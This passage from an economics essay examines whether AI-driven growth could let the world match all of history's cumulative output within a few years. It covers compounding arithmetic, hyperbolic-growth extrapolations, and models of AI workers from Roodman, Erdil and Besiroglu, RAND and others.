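| 50% | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 87% | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| 257% | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The table converts any forecast of steady growth into the number of years needed to match the output of all human history. The 10 to 15 percent growth attributed to Amodei would take about 13 to 15 years, and Aschenbrenner's 30 percent would take about nine. The pace implied by "10 times richer in 15 years", the phrase Moll and Imas examined, would take 12. Douglas's second world GDP would take 35 years if it never grew.

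Even at 20 to 30 percent growth a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, the world would take about nine to eleven years from today to produce as much as it has in all of human history. Because growth compounds, most of that output would come late. At 24 percent, which would match history in ten years, the first three years would produce only about 4.2 years' worth of present output, and the last three would produce more than half the ten-year total. Raising growth from 10 to 30 percent shortens the time needed by only about six and a half years. Cutting it from five years to three would require raising growth from 87 to 257 percent, so that output more than tripled every year.

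None of the faster rates has a precedent for the world economy. In De Long's figures without new goods, world output grew by about 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1970, much faster than in any other period of that length. The IMF's figures show growth of 6.7 percent in 2021, but that followed a fall of 2.7 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

Single countries have grown much faster. Guyana's output rose by 63 percent in 2022, and by 2025 it was about 6.5 times its 2019 level, an average increase of more than 36 percent a year. Guyana had begun pumping offshore oil, using equipment supplied by foreign companies and selling the oil to foreign customers, whereas the world economy has no outside suppliers or customers. Guyana's growth also didn't keep accelerating, and the IMF expects it to fall to 1.1 percent in 2031.

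### Musk's forecast and the meaning of "a few years"

Musk's forecast of a tenfold larger economy in ten years is nearly the same as the literal claim over that period, if he meant the world economy. Growing tenfold in ten years means a continuous growth rate of 0.23 a year, so the output of those years is (10 − 1) ÷ 0.23, or about 39 years of present output. (The figure of 44 mentioned earlier is higher because it counts each year at the level output reaches by its end. Letting output rise smoothly through the year is more accurate.) Those 39 years exceed a historical total of 35 years, but not the 42 years implied by Garrett and colleagues' figures.

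Ten years is rather long for "a few", but the growth needed over a shorter period depends on when one starts counting. Suppose Musk is right and the boom has been going for ten years. The world's cumulative output would then be 35 plus 39, or 74 years of output at today's rate. Annual output would be ten times today's, so C/Y would have fallen from 35 to 7.4. At the same growth rate, the world would produce as much in the next 4.3 years as in all the years before, including the first ten of the boom. If that growth continued, the time needed to match all previous output would approach three years, the economy's doubling time. Matching all previous output in three or four years therefore requires growth of about 26 percent a year if the count starts in the middle of a boom, but 257 percent a year if it covers the next three years and starts from ordinary growth.

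The later growth speeds up, the faster it must be to match the total output of human history within the original ten years. If growth jumped immediately, a steady 24 percent a year would be enough. If it stayed at 3 percent for the first five years, while companies built robots and data centres, the world economy would have to grow by a steady rate of about 71 percent a year for the next five.

### Counting only what AI adds

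The AI-only version requires faster growth, because the world would produce about 11.6 years' worth of present output over the next ten years even at 3 percent growth. AI would have to add 35 years' worth to that, for a total of about 46.6, which requires growth of 29 percent a year instead of 24. Musk's tenfold growth would produce 39 years' worth in total, or about 27 after subtracting ordinary growth, which is less than the 35 needed.

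Assuming 3 percent growth without AI, rather than 2 percent, makes little difference over a decade. At 2 percent, the world would produce about 11.1 years' worth of today's output, half a year less than at 3 percent. The assumption matters more over 24 years, because ordinary growth alone would by then have matched all of history's output, and AI would need to add the same amount again.

The historical total matters more than the baseline, but still not very much:

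| History's total, in years of present output | Growth needed to match it in 10 years | In 5 years | In 3 years | In 10 years, counting AI's addition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 79% | 234% | 27% |
| 35 | 24% | 87% | 257% | 29% |
| 45 | 29% | 100% | 298% | 33% |

If the total is 45 years of current world output instead of 30, the growth needed to match it in ten years rises only from 21 to 29 percent. Each extra percentage point of growth compounds for a decade, so a small increase in the rate makes up for a large increase in the target. Even a total of 70 years would require only about 37 percent. If Stone Age output was several times higher than De Long estimated, the required growth rate would change by less than it would if the deadline moved from ten years to eight.

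## Whether past speed-ups in growth can be projected forward

Matching history's output in ten years would take growth of 24 percent a year, about eight times today's rate. Growth has risen by a larger factor at least twice before. Tom Davidson (2021), in a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, points out that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent a year to 0.3 percent, then a few hundred to reach 3 percent. If the next tenfold rise were faster still, growth would reach 30 percent within a few decades. Several researchers have made forecasts like this by fitting curves to historical data. The oldest of these forecasts was for Friday, 13 November 2026, which has just passed.

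### Growth at a rising rate

An economy that grows exponentially has a constant growth rate, so it always takes the same time to double. Over the long run the world economy has grown faster than that, because its growth rate has risen. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on De Long's figures, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 1. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

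If each doubling of the economy took half as long as the one before, output would reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. For example, if the doublings took 1,000 years, then 500, 250, 125 and so on, their total would never exceed 2,000 years, so the economy would double infinitely many times by then.

A short equation covers both kinds of growth:

**growth rate = s × Y^B**

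Y is annual output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. For any B above zero, the equation implies that 1 ÷ Y^B falls by the same amount every year. It therefore eventually reaches zero, at which point Y is infinite. This happens after 1 ÷ (B × the present annual growth rate) years.

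The table starts from today's growth of 3 percent a year. Its last column uses the earlier estimate that all of history's output equals 35 years of present output.

| B | Rise in the growth rate when output doubles | Years until output is infinite | Years to match all of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | never | 24.0 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 338 | 23.9 |
| 0.55 | 46% | 62 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 34 | 21.8 |

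Even if growth accelerated so that output became infinite in 34 years, the economy would match history's total output only about two years sooner than if it grew at a constant 3 percent, because the acceleration starts slowly. For the claim to come true soon, growth would first have to jump well above its present rate.

### Four attempts to extend the past

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues published the 2026 forecast in *Science* in 1960. It was a forecast of population rather than economic output. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) describes how they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve put the population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, with a margin of five and a half years on the date. For 1960, this gave 2.7 billion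 people, doubling about every 30 years. For the start of 2026, it gave about 200 billion, doubling every six months. The actual figure is around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

World population stayed close to the formula's curve until the 1990s, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. But population growth had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year. A total can stay near a curve for a generation after its growth rate has departed from it. The date was also less certain than it looked. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, notes that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the 1960 data reasonably well.

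In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population estimates back a million years and added a theory of why growth had sped up. Like von Foerster, he found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size, so B was about 1. Garfinkel (2020) points out in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that if this trend had continued, growth would have become infinite early in this century. Kremer did not forecast this, because he allowed for the recent slowdown in population growth.

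The economist Robin Hanson doubted that history followed one smooth curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he extended De Long's output figures back two million years using other population estimates. He then fitted three periods of steady exponential growth, with gradual or sudden changes between them. The hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy every 6.3 years once it has fully taken over. The average error of this model was 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best single curve of von Foerster's type, which reached infinity in 2004.

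Each of Hanson's modes grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If a fourth mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. At a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the world would take about five months to produce as much as it had in all of history. Hanson's method is much less informative about when this would start. If every mode multiplies output by a similar factor, the fourth should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If every mode lasts for a similar number of its own doublings, the fourth should arrive in 2067 or 2075.

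That is a lot to infer from three speed-ups, one of which is the change from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. When he first wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and he explained the gap between that and 6.3 years by saying that industry was still taking over. If so, growth should have kept rising, but the doubling time has since lengthened to about 23 years.

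David Roodman (2020) made the most careful attempt in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for Open Philanthropy. In his data, world output grows from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people producing $400 each, in 1990 prices) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He used the equation above but added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that follows. The best-fitting B was about 0.55. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, output exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it still had not by AD 5000. When he started from actual 2019 output, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

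Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given year and comparing its forecast with the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far higher than forecast, and all four figures since 1990 were lower than forecast. Output in 2019 was close to his curve, which passes through roughly $80 trillion that year, but the curve was rising by 6 to 7 percent a year, about twice the actual rate. Similarly, world population in the 1980s was near von Foerster's curve but growing too slowly to stay there.

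The curve heads towards infinity in 2047, about 21 years away, which implies growth of about 9 percent a year now. Even if growth jumped to that rate tomorrow and then followed the curve, the world would need about 14 years to match the total output of human history.

### More people, more ideas

These forecasts have a common explanation, which Kremer set out most fully. Suppose a million people find enough new ways of growing and storing food to raise output by 1 percent in a century. Parents use the extra food to raise more surviving children, until the population has also grown by 1 percent and everyone is back to bare subsistence. When there are two million people, they find new methods twice as fast, and growth rises to 2 percent a century. More output therefore leads to more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further.

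Ideas can do this because people can share them without using them up. Two farmers can't plough with the same ox at the same time, but they can both use the same design of plough.

In Roodman's worked example, a modern economy has four inputs: labour, machinery, skills and technology. It starts with one unit of each and an output of one. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, as adding a second identical economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input, bringing each to six. Tripling labour, machinery and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, and it would grow 49-fold in the third if the process continued.

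Most economists' models don't explode like this. In the standard one, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, technology improves at a constant rate that nothing in the economy can change. Long-run growth is steady in this model only because Solow assumed that constant rate. Economies spend more on research as they get richer, and growth can easily accelerate in a model that includes this.

### Steady growth and falling birth rates

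The best and most recent evidence against projecting the acceleration forward is that output per person in the United States, which economists usually treat as the frontier of technology, has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and none of them raised the rate for long. Growth in world output did speed up during much of that period, but partly because poorer countries were adopting methods that richer ones already had, which they can do only until they catch up.

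Davidson replies that the theory of people and ideas can also explain the steady growth. From about 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Labour stopped being an accumulable input, one that people can increase by investing output. Extra output still paid for more machines and research, but without more people these were not enough to make growth accelerate. Davidson argues that if AI did the work of the extra people, investing output could once again increase labour.

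This is a good reply, but it weakens the extrapolations. If falling birth rates broke the loop in the nineteenth century, then a curve fitted mostly to earlier data describes a process that has since stopped. Only the right kind of AI would restart it in time for 2047, and the curve provides no evidence of whether or when such AI will arrive. The forecast therefore describes only what would follow if it existed.

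Davidson also has an argument for people who trust none of these theories. Growth rates have risen enormously before, nobody fully understands why, and a little over a century of steady growth is too short a time to rule out another rise. That seems right for the long run. But the claim that AI will *soon* outproduce history is about the near future, where Davidson himself gives more weight to the steady trend because the data behind it are newer and better.

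### Poor data and sudden jumps

De Long's method of estimating ancient incomes assumes that extra food leads to extra people, which is half of the theory of people and ideas, so his figures can't independently test that theory. Garfinkel traced the population estimates to their origins and found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

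Using population figures up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that B was between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so growth may not have accelerated at all before the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that a single change from slow growth in farming economies to fast growth in industrial ones fits the evidence at least as well as a smooth acceleration over thousands of years.

One argument in Christiano's long reply uses compounding to argue that population growth sped up. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had been growing at that rate since 10,000 BC, then it must have grown about 13,000-fold before AD 1. Nobody thinks it grew anywhere near that much, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But he accepted that the argument depends on the figure for AD 1. If the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold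 growth in the earlier period, which is believable, so it no longer provides evidence of acceleration.

Christiano thinks the remaining data still favour a smooth acceleration, because growth clearly kept rising after 1500, a period with better figures. Garfinkel replies, probably correctly, that data from those centuries can't settle the question, since a one-off transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same. Christiano also argues that a model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

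Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the critique focused too much on a B of 1, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. But the size of B matters a good deal for a claim about the next few years, because at today's growth rate a B of 0.1 puts the singularity more than three centuries away.

Garfinkel and Roodman also disagree about how much a simple model can leave out. Before 1800, farmers got nearly all their energy from plants, animals, wind and water. Most of them could not read, and hardly anyone did organised research. Garfinkel doubts that population size mattered more than these conditions. He notes that, under the theory, a world with as many hunter-gatherers as there are people today should soon innovate faster than the modern economy, though he admits that this example stretches the theory unfairly. Roodman answers that "technology" in these models covers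 anything that lets people produce more from the same inputs, including laws and customs, and that larger populations try out more of those too.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* reviews this dispute and still judges the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the accelerating pattern. Earlier essays by the same writer had relied on that pattern.

Even if growth sped up in separate jumps, another jump could still be likely. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps, one with farming and one with industry, would put the odds of at least one more above 50 percent. Roodman also finds jumps plausible, but gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. With only two cases, either view is defensible, and neither indicates when another jump would happen.

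### What an infinite forecast means

World output can't be infinite, so any model that predicts infinite output by some date must fail before then. One reason these models fail is that they treat innovation as continuous and instantaneous. They assume that an idea raises output everywhere the moment someone has it, and that the extra output immediately funds the next idea, but real factories take years to build. Roodman's example with four inputs moves in steps of a generation, so its output becomes enormous but never infinite.

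Roodman's basic model also omits natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, simulated output took off as before and then collapsed. He doesn't regard this as a forecast, but it shows that a model can reproduce past acceleration without predicting endless growth. That impossible prediction is therefore not enough to reject every model of accelerating growth. Models of steady growth have problems too. Davidson found that most of those that try to explain steady growth work only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and that a slight change sends growth towards zero or infinity.

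Whether the infinity discredits a nearer forecast depends on how soon the model breaks down. Von Foerster's formula was useful for about 30 years after 1960. It had to fail eventually, because a pregnancy takes nine months and a population can't double in six months. But the formula failed decades before reaching that limit, at growth of about 2 percent a year, when people chose to have smaller families. Rocha (2026) says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster wrote the paper tongue in cheek and expected social or biological limits to intervene.

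On Roodman's curve, growth reaches 20 percent a year about ten years before output becomes infinite, and 30 percent about seven years before. To predict explosive growth correctly, the model would have to stay accurate until it was within a decade of predicting infinite output, which is impossible. It might, since no known law stops an economy from growing by 30 percent a year. But at those rates the economy would double every two to four years, and delays the model leaves out, such as the time needed to build a power station, would matter far more than they did in the Middle Ages.

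Past growth rates have changed by a factor of ten or more, so the claim can't be dismissed just because growth has been around 3 percent for as long as anyone can remember. A farmer in 1700, used to much slower growth, could have reasoned the same way and been wrong. Christiano, who defends the accelerating pattern, concludes only "maybe, maybe not" about a coming take-off, and says the pattern mainly leads him to look at what is happening in technology. The past changes took place over centuries, in economies where people did all the thinking, so they cannot show whether machines will now do what a growing population once did. That depends on what the machines can do and how much of the economy's work they can take over.

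## How machines that replace workers could speed up growth

Companies can order more machines from a factory, but not more people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) divides economic history by the input that was hardest to increase. Before the Industrial Revolution that input was land, so population growth kept returning people to subsistence. Since then it has been labour. Machines have multiplied much faster than workers, and output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold, with wages rising alongside it. Korinek argues that if AI and robots could do every job, investment could increase every input.

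Korinek's equation for this last age leaves out land, although land would still exist. The next few pages do the same, because the basic argument is easier to follow before the limits set by land, energy and slow tasks are added.

### Why more ovens are not enough

Economists use a formula called a production function to calculate output from inputs. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

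**Y = A × K^(1−a) × L^a**

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is total factor productivity and a is the labour share. In the examples below, a is two-thirds, a common textbook value slightly above the 60 percent mentioned earlier.

If a bakery doubles both its ovens and its bakers, it bakes twice as much bread. If it doubles only the ovens, output is multiplied by 2 to the power of one-third, a rise of 26 percent. Each oven then produces 37 percent less bread, because the same bakers tend twice as many ovens.

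The bakery pays for new ovens with money from the bread it sells, and old ovens wear out. As it adds ovens, each one produces less bread on average, until the money set aside for investment is only enough to replace the worn-out ones. Growth then stops unless the bakery finds better recipes or more bakers. For the same reason, long-run growth in the standard model depends on technology and population, however much a country invests.

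### When output can buy workers

Suppose that anyone can build a machine worker for a price c, and that it does any job as well as an average person. Total labour is then H + M, where H is the number of human workers and M is the number of machine workers. At first there are few machines, and the economy behaves much as it did before. Once machines vastly outnumber people, H is a negligible share of total labour, and investors can buy more of everything that production needs.

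Let W be the total value of all machines, including machine workers. With a Cobb-Douglas function, output is highest when a fraction a of W consists of machine workers and the rest is other capital. So K is (1−a)W, and M is aW ÷ c. Putting these into the production function gives:

Y = A × [(1−a)W]^(1−a) × [aW ÷ c]^a

The two powers of W add up to one, so this simplifies to Y = B × W, where B depends only on A, a and c. Doubling W now doubles output, and the bakery's problem has disappeared because every new oven comes with a baker. If society invests a fraction s of its output and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year, then output grows at this rate:

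**growth rate = s × B − d**

No term in this formula shrinks as the economy gets larger, so growth can continue at the same rate without new inventions. If machines worth $100 produce $150 of output a year, society invests 20 percent of that output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 25 percent a year.

The growth rate depends heavily on the price of a machine worker. Halving that price, c, raises B by 59 percent. If AI also improves technology, A rises and growth speeds up instead of staying constant.

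### A hundred million AI workers

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to the United States in *Taking AGI Literally*, an April 2026 draft. He starts with 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to one person, and assumes that their number doubles every year. The 100 million is roughly how many AI chips he expects to exist in 2030, counted in units of Nvidia's H100. He regards yearly doubling as a conservative extension of current trends.

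The draft assumes a labour share of two-thirds and mistakenly puts the resulting growth at one-third a year. If all labour doubles and capital stays fixed, output is multiplied by 2 to the power of two-thirds, a 59 percent increase. But total labour doesn't double in the first year, because the country also has about 170 million human workers. Doubling the number of AI workers from 100 million to 200 million raises the total from 270 million to 370 million, and output by 23 percent.

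| Year | AI workers at the end of the year | Growth in output with capital fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 23% |
| 2 | 400 million | 33% |
| 3 | 800 million | 43% |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 49% |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 54% |

Cunningham adds that capital would grow too, so output would "pretty soon" be roughly doubling every year. Reaching that rate would probably take about a decade. If the country starts with capital worth three years of output, invests a fifth of its output in new capital, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, growth passes 60 percent in the fifth year and reaches 88 percent in the tenth. Growth starts slowly because capital can't double in a year until annual output is several times larger than the capital stock.

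Growth would start even more slowly for the world as a whole. If the world has 3.5 billion workers, doubling the number of AI workers from 100 million to 200 million adds 1.8 percent to output, and the fifth doubling adds 20 percent. So even on these assumptions, explosive growth in world output would start several years after AI workers first appeared in large numbers.

Cunningham considers an objection he used to make himself, that an unlimited supply of online workers might not be worth very much. Companies can already hire people overseas to work online, often cheaply, yet they do so for only a small part of their work. He now attributes this limited hiring to the quality of the labour on offer, since many highly paid people already do their whole job over the internet.

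The weaker step is counting one chip as one worker. Cunningham's definition of AGI includes doing physical tasks through a robot, but he doesn't estimate how many robots there would be. The calculation is therefore most plausible for office work. For the rest of the economy, the number of robots matters at least as much as the number of chips.

### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap AI workers would have to be for economic growth to exceed 30 percent a year. They used American figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, set the labour share at 70 percent, and assumed no technical progress. In their model, growth passes that threshold if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the investment rate. With an investment rate of 20 percent, which is normal for a Western country,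 the limit is about $15,000.

Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000. They used a figure of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain, or about 3 × 10^22 a year, and divided it by the roughly 2 × 10^18 operations a year that a dollar's worth of AI hardware performed. The calculation assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, and it excludes the cost of a robot body.

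In this model, growth is proportional to c^(−0.7), so other prices are easy to check:

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth a year, before subtracting wear |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 150% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $1.5 million | 1.2% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives too little weight to how quickly machines lose value. It assumes that they lose far less than 30 percent of their value each year, but AI chips go out of date quickly. If machines lost 10 percent a year, growth at $15,000 would be about 20 percent instead of 30. Building delays seem to matter less, since growth fell only slightly when the two researchers spread the effect of each investment over a few years.

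Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, studied what happens in the very long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, distinguishes work that an economy can't keep growing without, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts. He assumes that AI can eventually do all of it, given enough computing power. He then shows that AI will take over all the essential work, and that total output will approach this form:

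Output = A × (computing power + the computing power that human workers save)

The formula omits a small extra term for supplementary work that only people do. The Cobb-Douglas function multiplies the contributions of people and machines, so a shortage of people limits output. In Restrepo's long run, people's work instead adds to what machines produce without limiting it, and output grows as fast as computing power.

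By the figures Restrepo cites, the world's computing power grew 1,000-fold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. Output would not necessarily grow at that rate after AGI. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, and computing grew quickly in those years partly because it kept getting cheaper. In the long run he models, its price stops falling relative to other goods. He describes what output would depend on after AGI but doesn't forecast how fast it would grow. He also finds no singularity, even when AI does all the essential scientific work.

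In this model, an employer would pay a person as much as it would cost to run an AI that does the same work, so wages don't fall to zero. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI. But they stop rising with output, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo also cites estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. At 10^18, an AI worker would cost $15 million at Erdil and Besiroglu's hardware prices, and the growth in their model would fall to about a quarter of a percent a year. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at the same brain estimate Cunningham's 100 million chips would be equivalent to only about 100,000 workers.

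These figures are a rough guide at best, because an AI may need less computing than a brain to do the same job. Costs are also falling. If the price of AI work fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for reaching a given benchmark score, even a thousandfold difference would disappear in less than three years. Robots are not getting cheaper nearly that fast, so the price of a machine worker that can do physical jobs is much harder to estimate.

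### What the models predict

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tested how much these results depend on the choice of model. He took a range of models that economists had designed to study the steady growth of the past century and changed one assumption, so that capital could replace labour very effectively. With that change, the models typically predicted growth of more than 30 percent a year. Davidson calls such growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he gave it a probability of 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

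Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and people's preference for human services, and found none decisive. But they warned against confidence in their estimate, because they were applying economic models to conditions nobody has observed. They also described Robin Hanson's 2001 model, in which growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, close to the rate at which computers were improving.

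In other models, AI takes over work gradually. In Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, tasks differ in how much computation they need, and AI takes over harder ones as computing power grows. The results depend on how many very hard tasks there are. If there is a limit to how hard the tasks people do can be, wages surge and then collapse, even before AI can do everything. Korinek puts growth at about 2 percent a year in one of the paper's scenarios and 18 percent in another.

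Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that anyone can run online with their own assumptions. In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes factors that slow this loop, such as energy limits, the cost of investing quickly, and tasks that improve slowly. It is designed to compare scenarios, so it doesn't give a single prediction.

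The table shows how long the world would take to match all of history's output if output grew at each model's rate from now on. It uses the earlier estimate that history's total equals 35 years of output at the present level.

| Model | Growth a year | Years to match history |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's 2001 model | about 40% | 7.6 |
| Davidson's altered growth models | above 30% | less than 8.8 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, with AI workers at $15,000 | 30% | 8.8 |
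| Korinek and Suh, faster scenario | 18% | 11.6 |
| RAND, autonomous AI, average | 5.8% | 19.3 |

Even the fastest of these would take more than seven years. The last row comes from a study with equally bold assumptions about AI but much slower growth.

### Why RAND's figure is so much lower

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two hypothetical futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI can only assist people. In "Agent World", it can work on its own and replace both workers and researchers. Sytsma simulated each future 1,000 times, using different values for the unknown quantities.

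Growth averaged 5.8 percent a year in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World, barely more than the 1.8 percent he projected without AI. The gap averaged 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy, although a few runs with very high growth pulled that average up. In 2 percent of runs Tool World grew slightly faster, because AI agents were few and inefficient.

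Sytsma gets these modest figures even while assuming that AI is capable. Each agent does the work of between one and ten people and can replace a person perfectly. The model also assumes that the agents are safe and that people don't riot or pass laws against them. It uses the same Cobb-Douglas function as the models that produce explosive growth.

The main difference is that most of Sytsma's simulated economies have far fewer AI workers. He assumes that society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output on computing hardware. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a society that invests 20 percent of its output does best by spending 14 percent of output on AI workers. Sytsma also lets the number of agents that a given amount of hardware can run vary by a factor of 1,000, and some of his simulated economies have less than a tenth as many agents as people. Computing in his simulations gets cheaper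 by only 15 percent a year. When he tested which assumptions best predicted the gap in growth, the number of agents per unit of hardware was the strongest predictor, and spending on hardware was also among the strongest.

The other difference is that 5.8 percent is an average over 20 years. An economy growing 2 percent a year for 15 years and then 18 percent a year for five would have the same average. Agent World does speed up late. In runs where AI made up at least 90 percent of researchers, its growth was far ahead of Tool World's by 2045, though the report gives the gap as 15, 25 and 30 percentage points in different places. Tool World grows about 2 percent a year, so these gaps would put Agent World's growth at about 17, 27 or 32 percent, and only the last is past the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

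Sytsma and the explosive-growth researchers mostly agree about how an economy full of AI workers would behave, but disagree about how soon there would be enough of them. That timing matters most for a claim about the next few years, and Sytsma's wide ranges reflect the uncertainty about it better than any single figure would. But some of Sytsma's assumptions already look too cautious, particularly the 15 percent fall in computing costs, which leaves out most of the improvement in AI software.

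### Whether AI is just more capital

Many economists would object that AI is only another kind of capital. Looms, tractors and computers all replaced workers at some tasks, and each time people moved to other tasks and growth stayed fairly steady. On this view, AI will make workers more productive without changing this pattern.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the word "capital" is misleading here. *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an AGI that could found companies, do research and learn to operate an unfamiliar robot after a little practice. This AGI would find its own uses, as workers and entrepreneurs do, whereas somebody has to find a use for a tractor.

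His argument combines two familiar ideas that he set out earlier in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*. The first, which economists apply to people, is that labour keeps its value as a population grows because the newcomers find useful things to do, though wages may dip for a while. The second, which they apply to products, is that companies learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. He argues that both would apply to AGI, so its value would hold up as its numbers grew, while its cost kept falling. Making more of it would become ever more profitable, and its numbers would grow extremely fast.

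Byrnes points out that something similar has happened before, when a few thousand early humans became eight billion people. Nature has much faster examples, such as the cyanobacterium, which is in effect a solar-powered factory that can build a copy of itself in a day.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that AI must behave like a tractor because both count as capital. But the evidence that labour keeps its value comes from people, who bring new demand as well as the ability to work. AI workers would add to supply, and the extra demand would have to come from their owners or from whatever goals the AI workers had. Costs could also rise with scale if chips or electricity ran short.

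Calling AGI capital or labour makes no difference to the mathematics. Sytsma notes that Korinek and Suh count it as capital while he counts it as labour, and both find that it can raise growth a great deal. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Machines can make up for a shortage of people if the elasticity is very high, but if it is below one, the shortage limits output however many machines there are. Past machines could replace people at some tasks but still needed them for others, so they behaved like the extra ovens. Sytsma cites research suggesting that present AI also works mostly alongside people. The objection therefore applies to AI that can do only some jobs, but not to AI that can do them all.

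### If people prefer people

Some services might need a person no matter how capable machines become. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects workers to move into a "relational sector", where the human being is part of what the customer is paying for. He compares this to the move of 40 percent of American workers from farms to factories and offices.

Philip Trammell shows how much difference even a mild preference of this kind could make. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines people who get satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L according to this formula:

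satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only one, so these people could live quite happily without human services. But each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, while human services stay scarce. The table shows what these people would spend if L stays at 1.

| Quantity of machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services | Growth in real output while machine-made goods grow 30% a year |
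|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 27% |
| 5 | 52% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.4% |

The last column gives growth in chained output, which slows for the same reason as in Trammell's string quartet example. This is a problem for Cunningham's answer to the objection, which is that a taste for human services would affect workers' share of national income, but the output of everything else would still double every year. He is right about that, and people would have many more things. But if they spent almost nothing on those things, real GDP would hardly grow, and the claim about output would be false.

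Trammell nevertheless doubts that human services will dominate spending, partly because they take time to consume. Most people would pay to avoid sitting through most films, and once machines can provide much better entertainment, spending an evening with a human performer will mean giving up something more enjoyable. Restrepo similarly argues that if an AI could diagnose a sick child better than any doctor, few parents would refuse it because it lacked a human touch.

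Another reason is that companies keep inventing new things to buy. Coca-Cola's original drink has an identity that no rival can copy, yet its share of American soda sales fell from more than 50 percent in 1940 to less than 20 percent today, as other companies brought out hundreds of alternatives. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unable to foresee cars and smartphones, might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on songs. Trammell expects AI to invent new goods too, so people won't tire of what machines can make.

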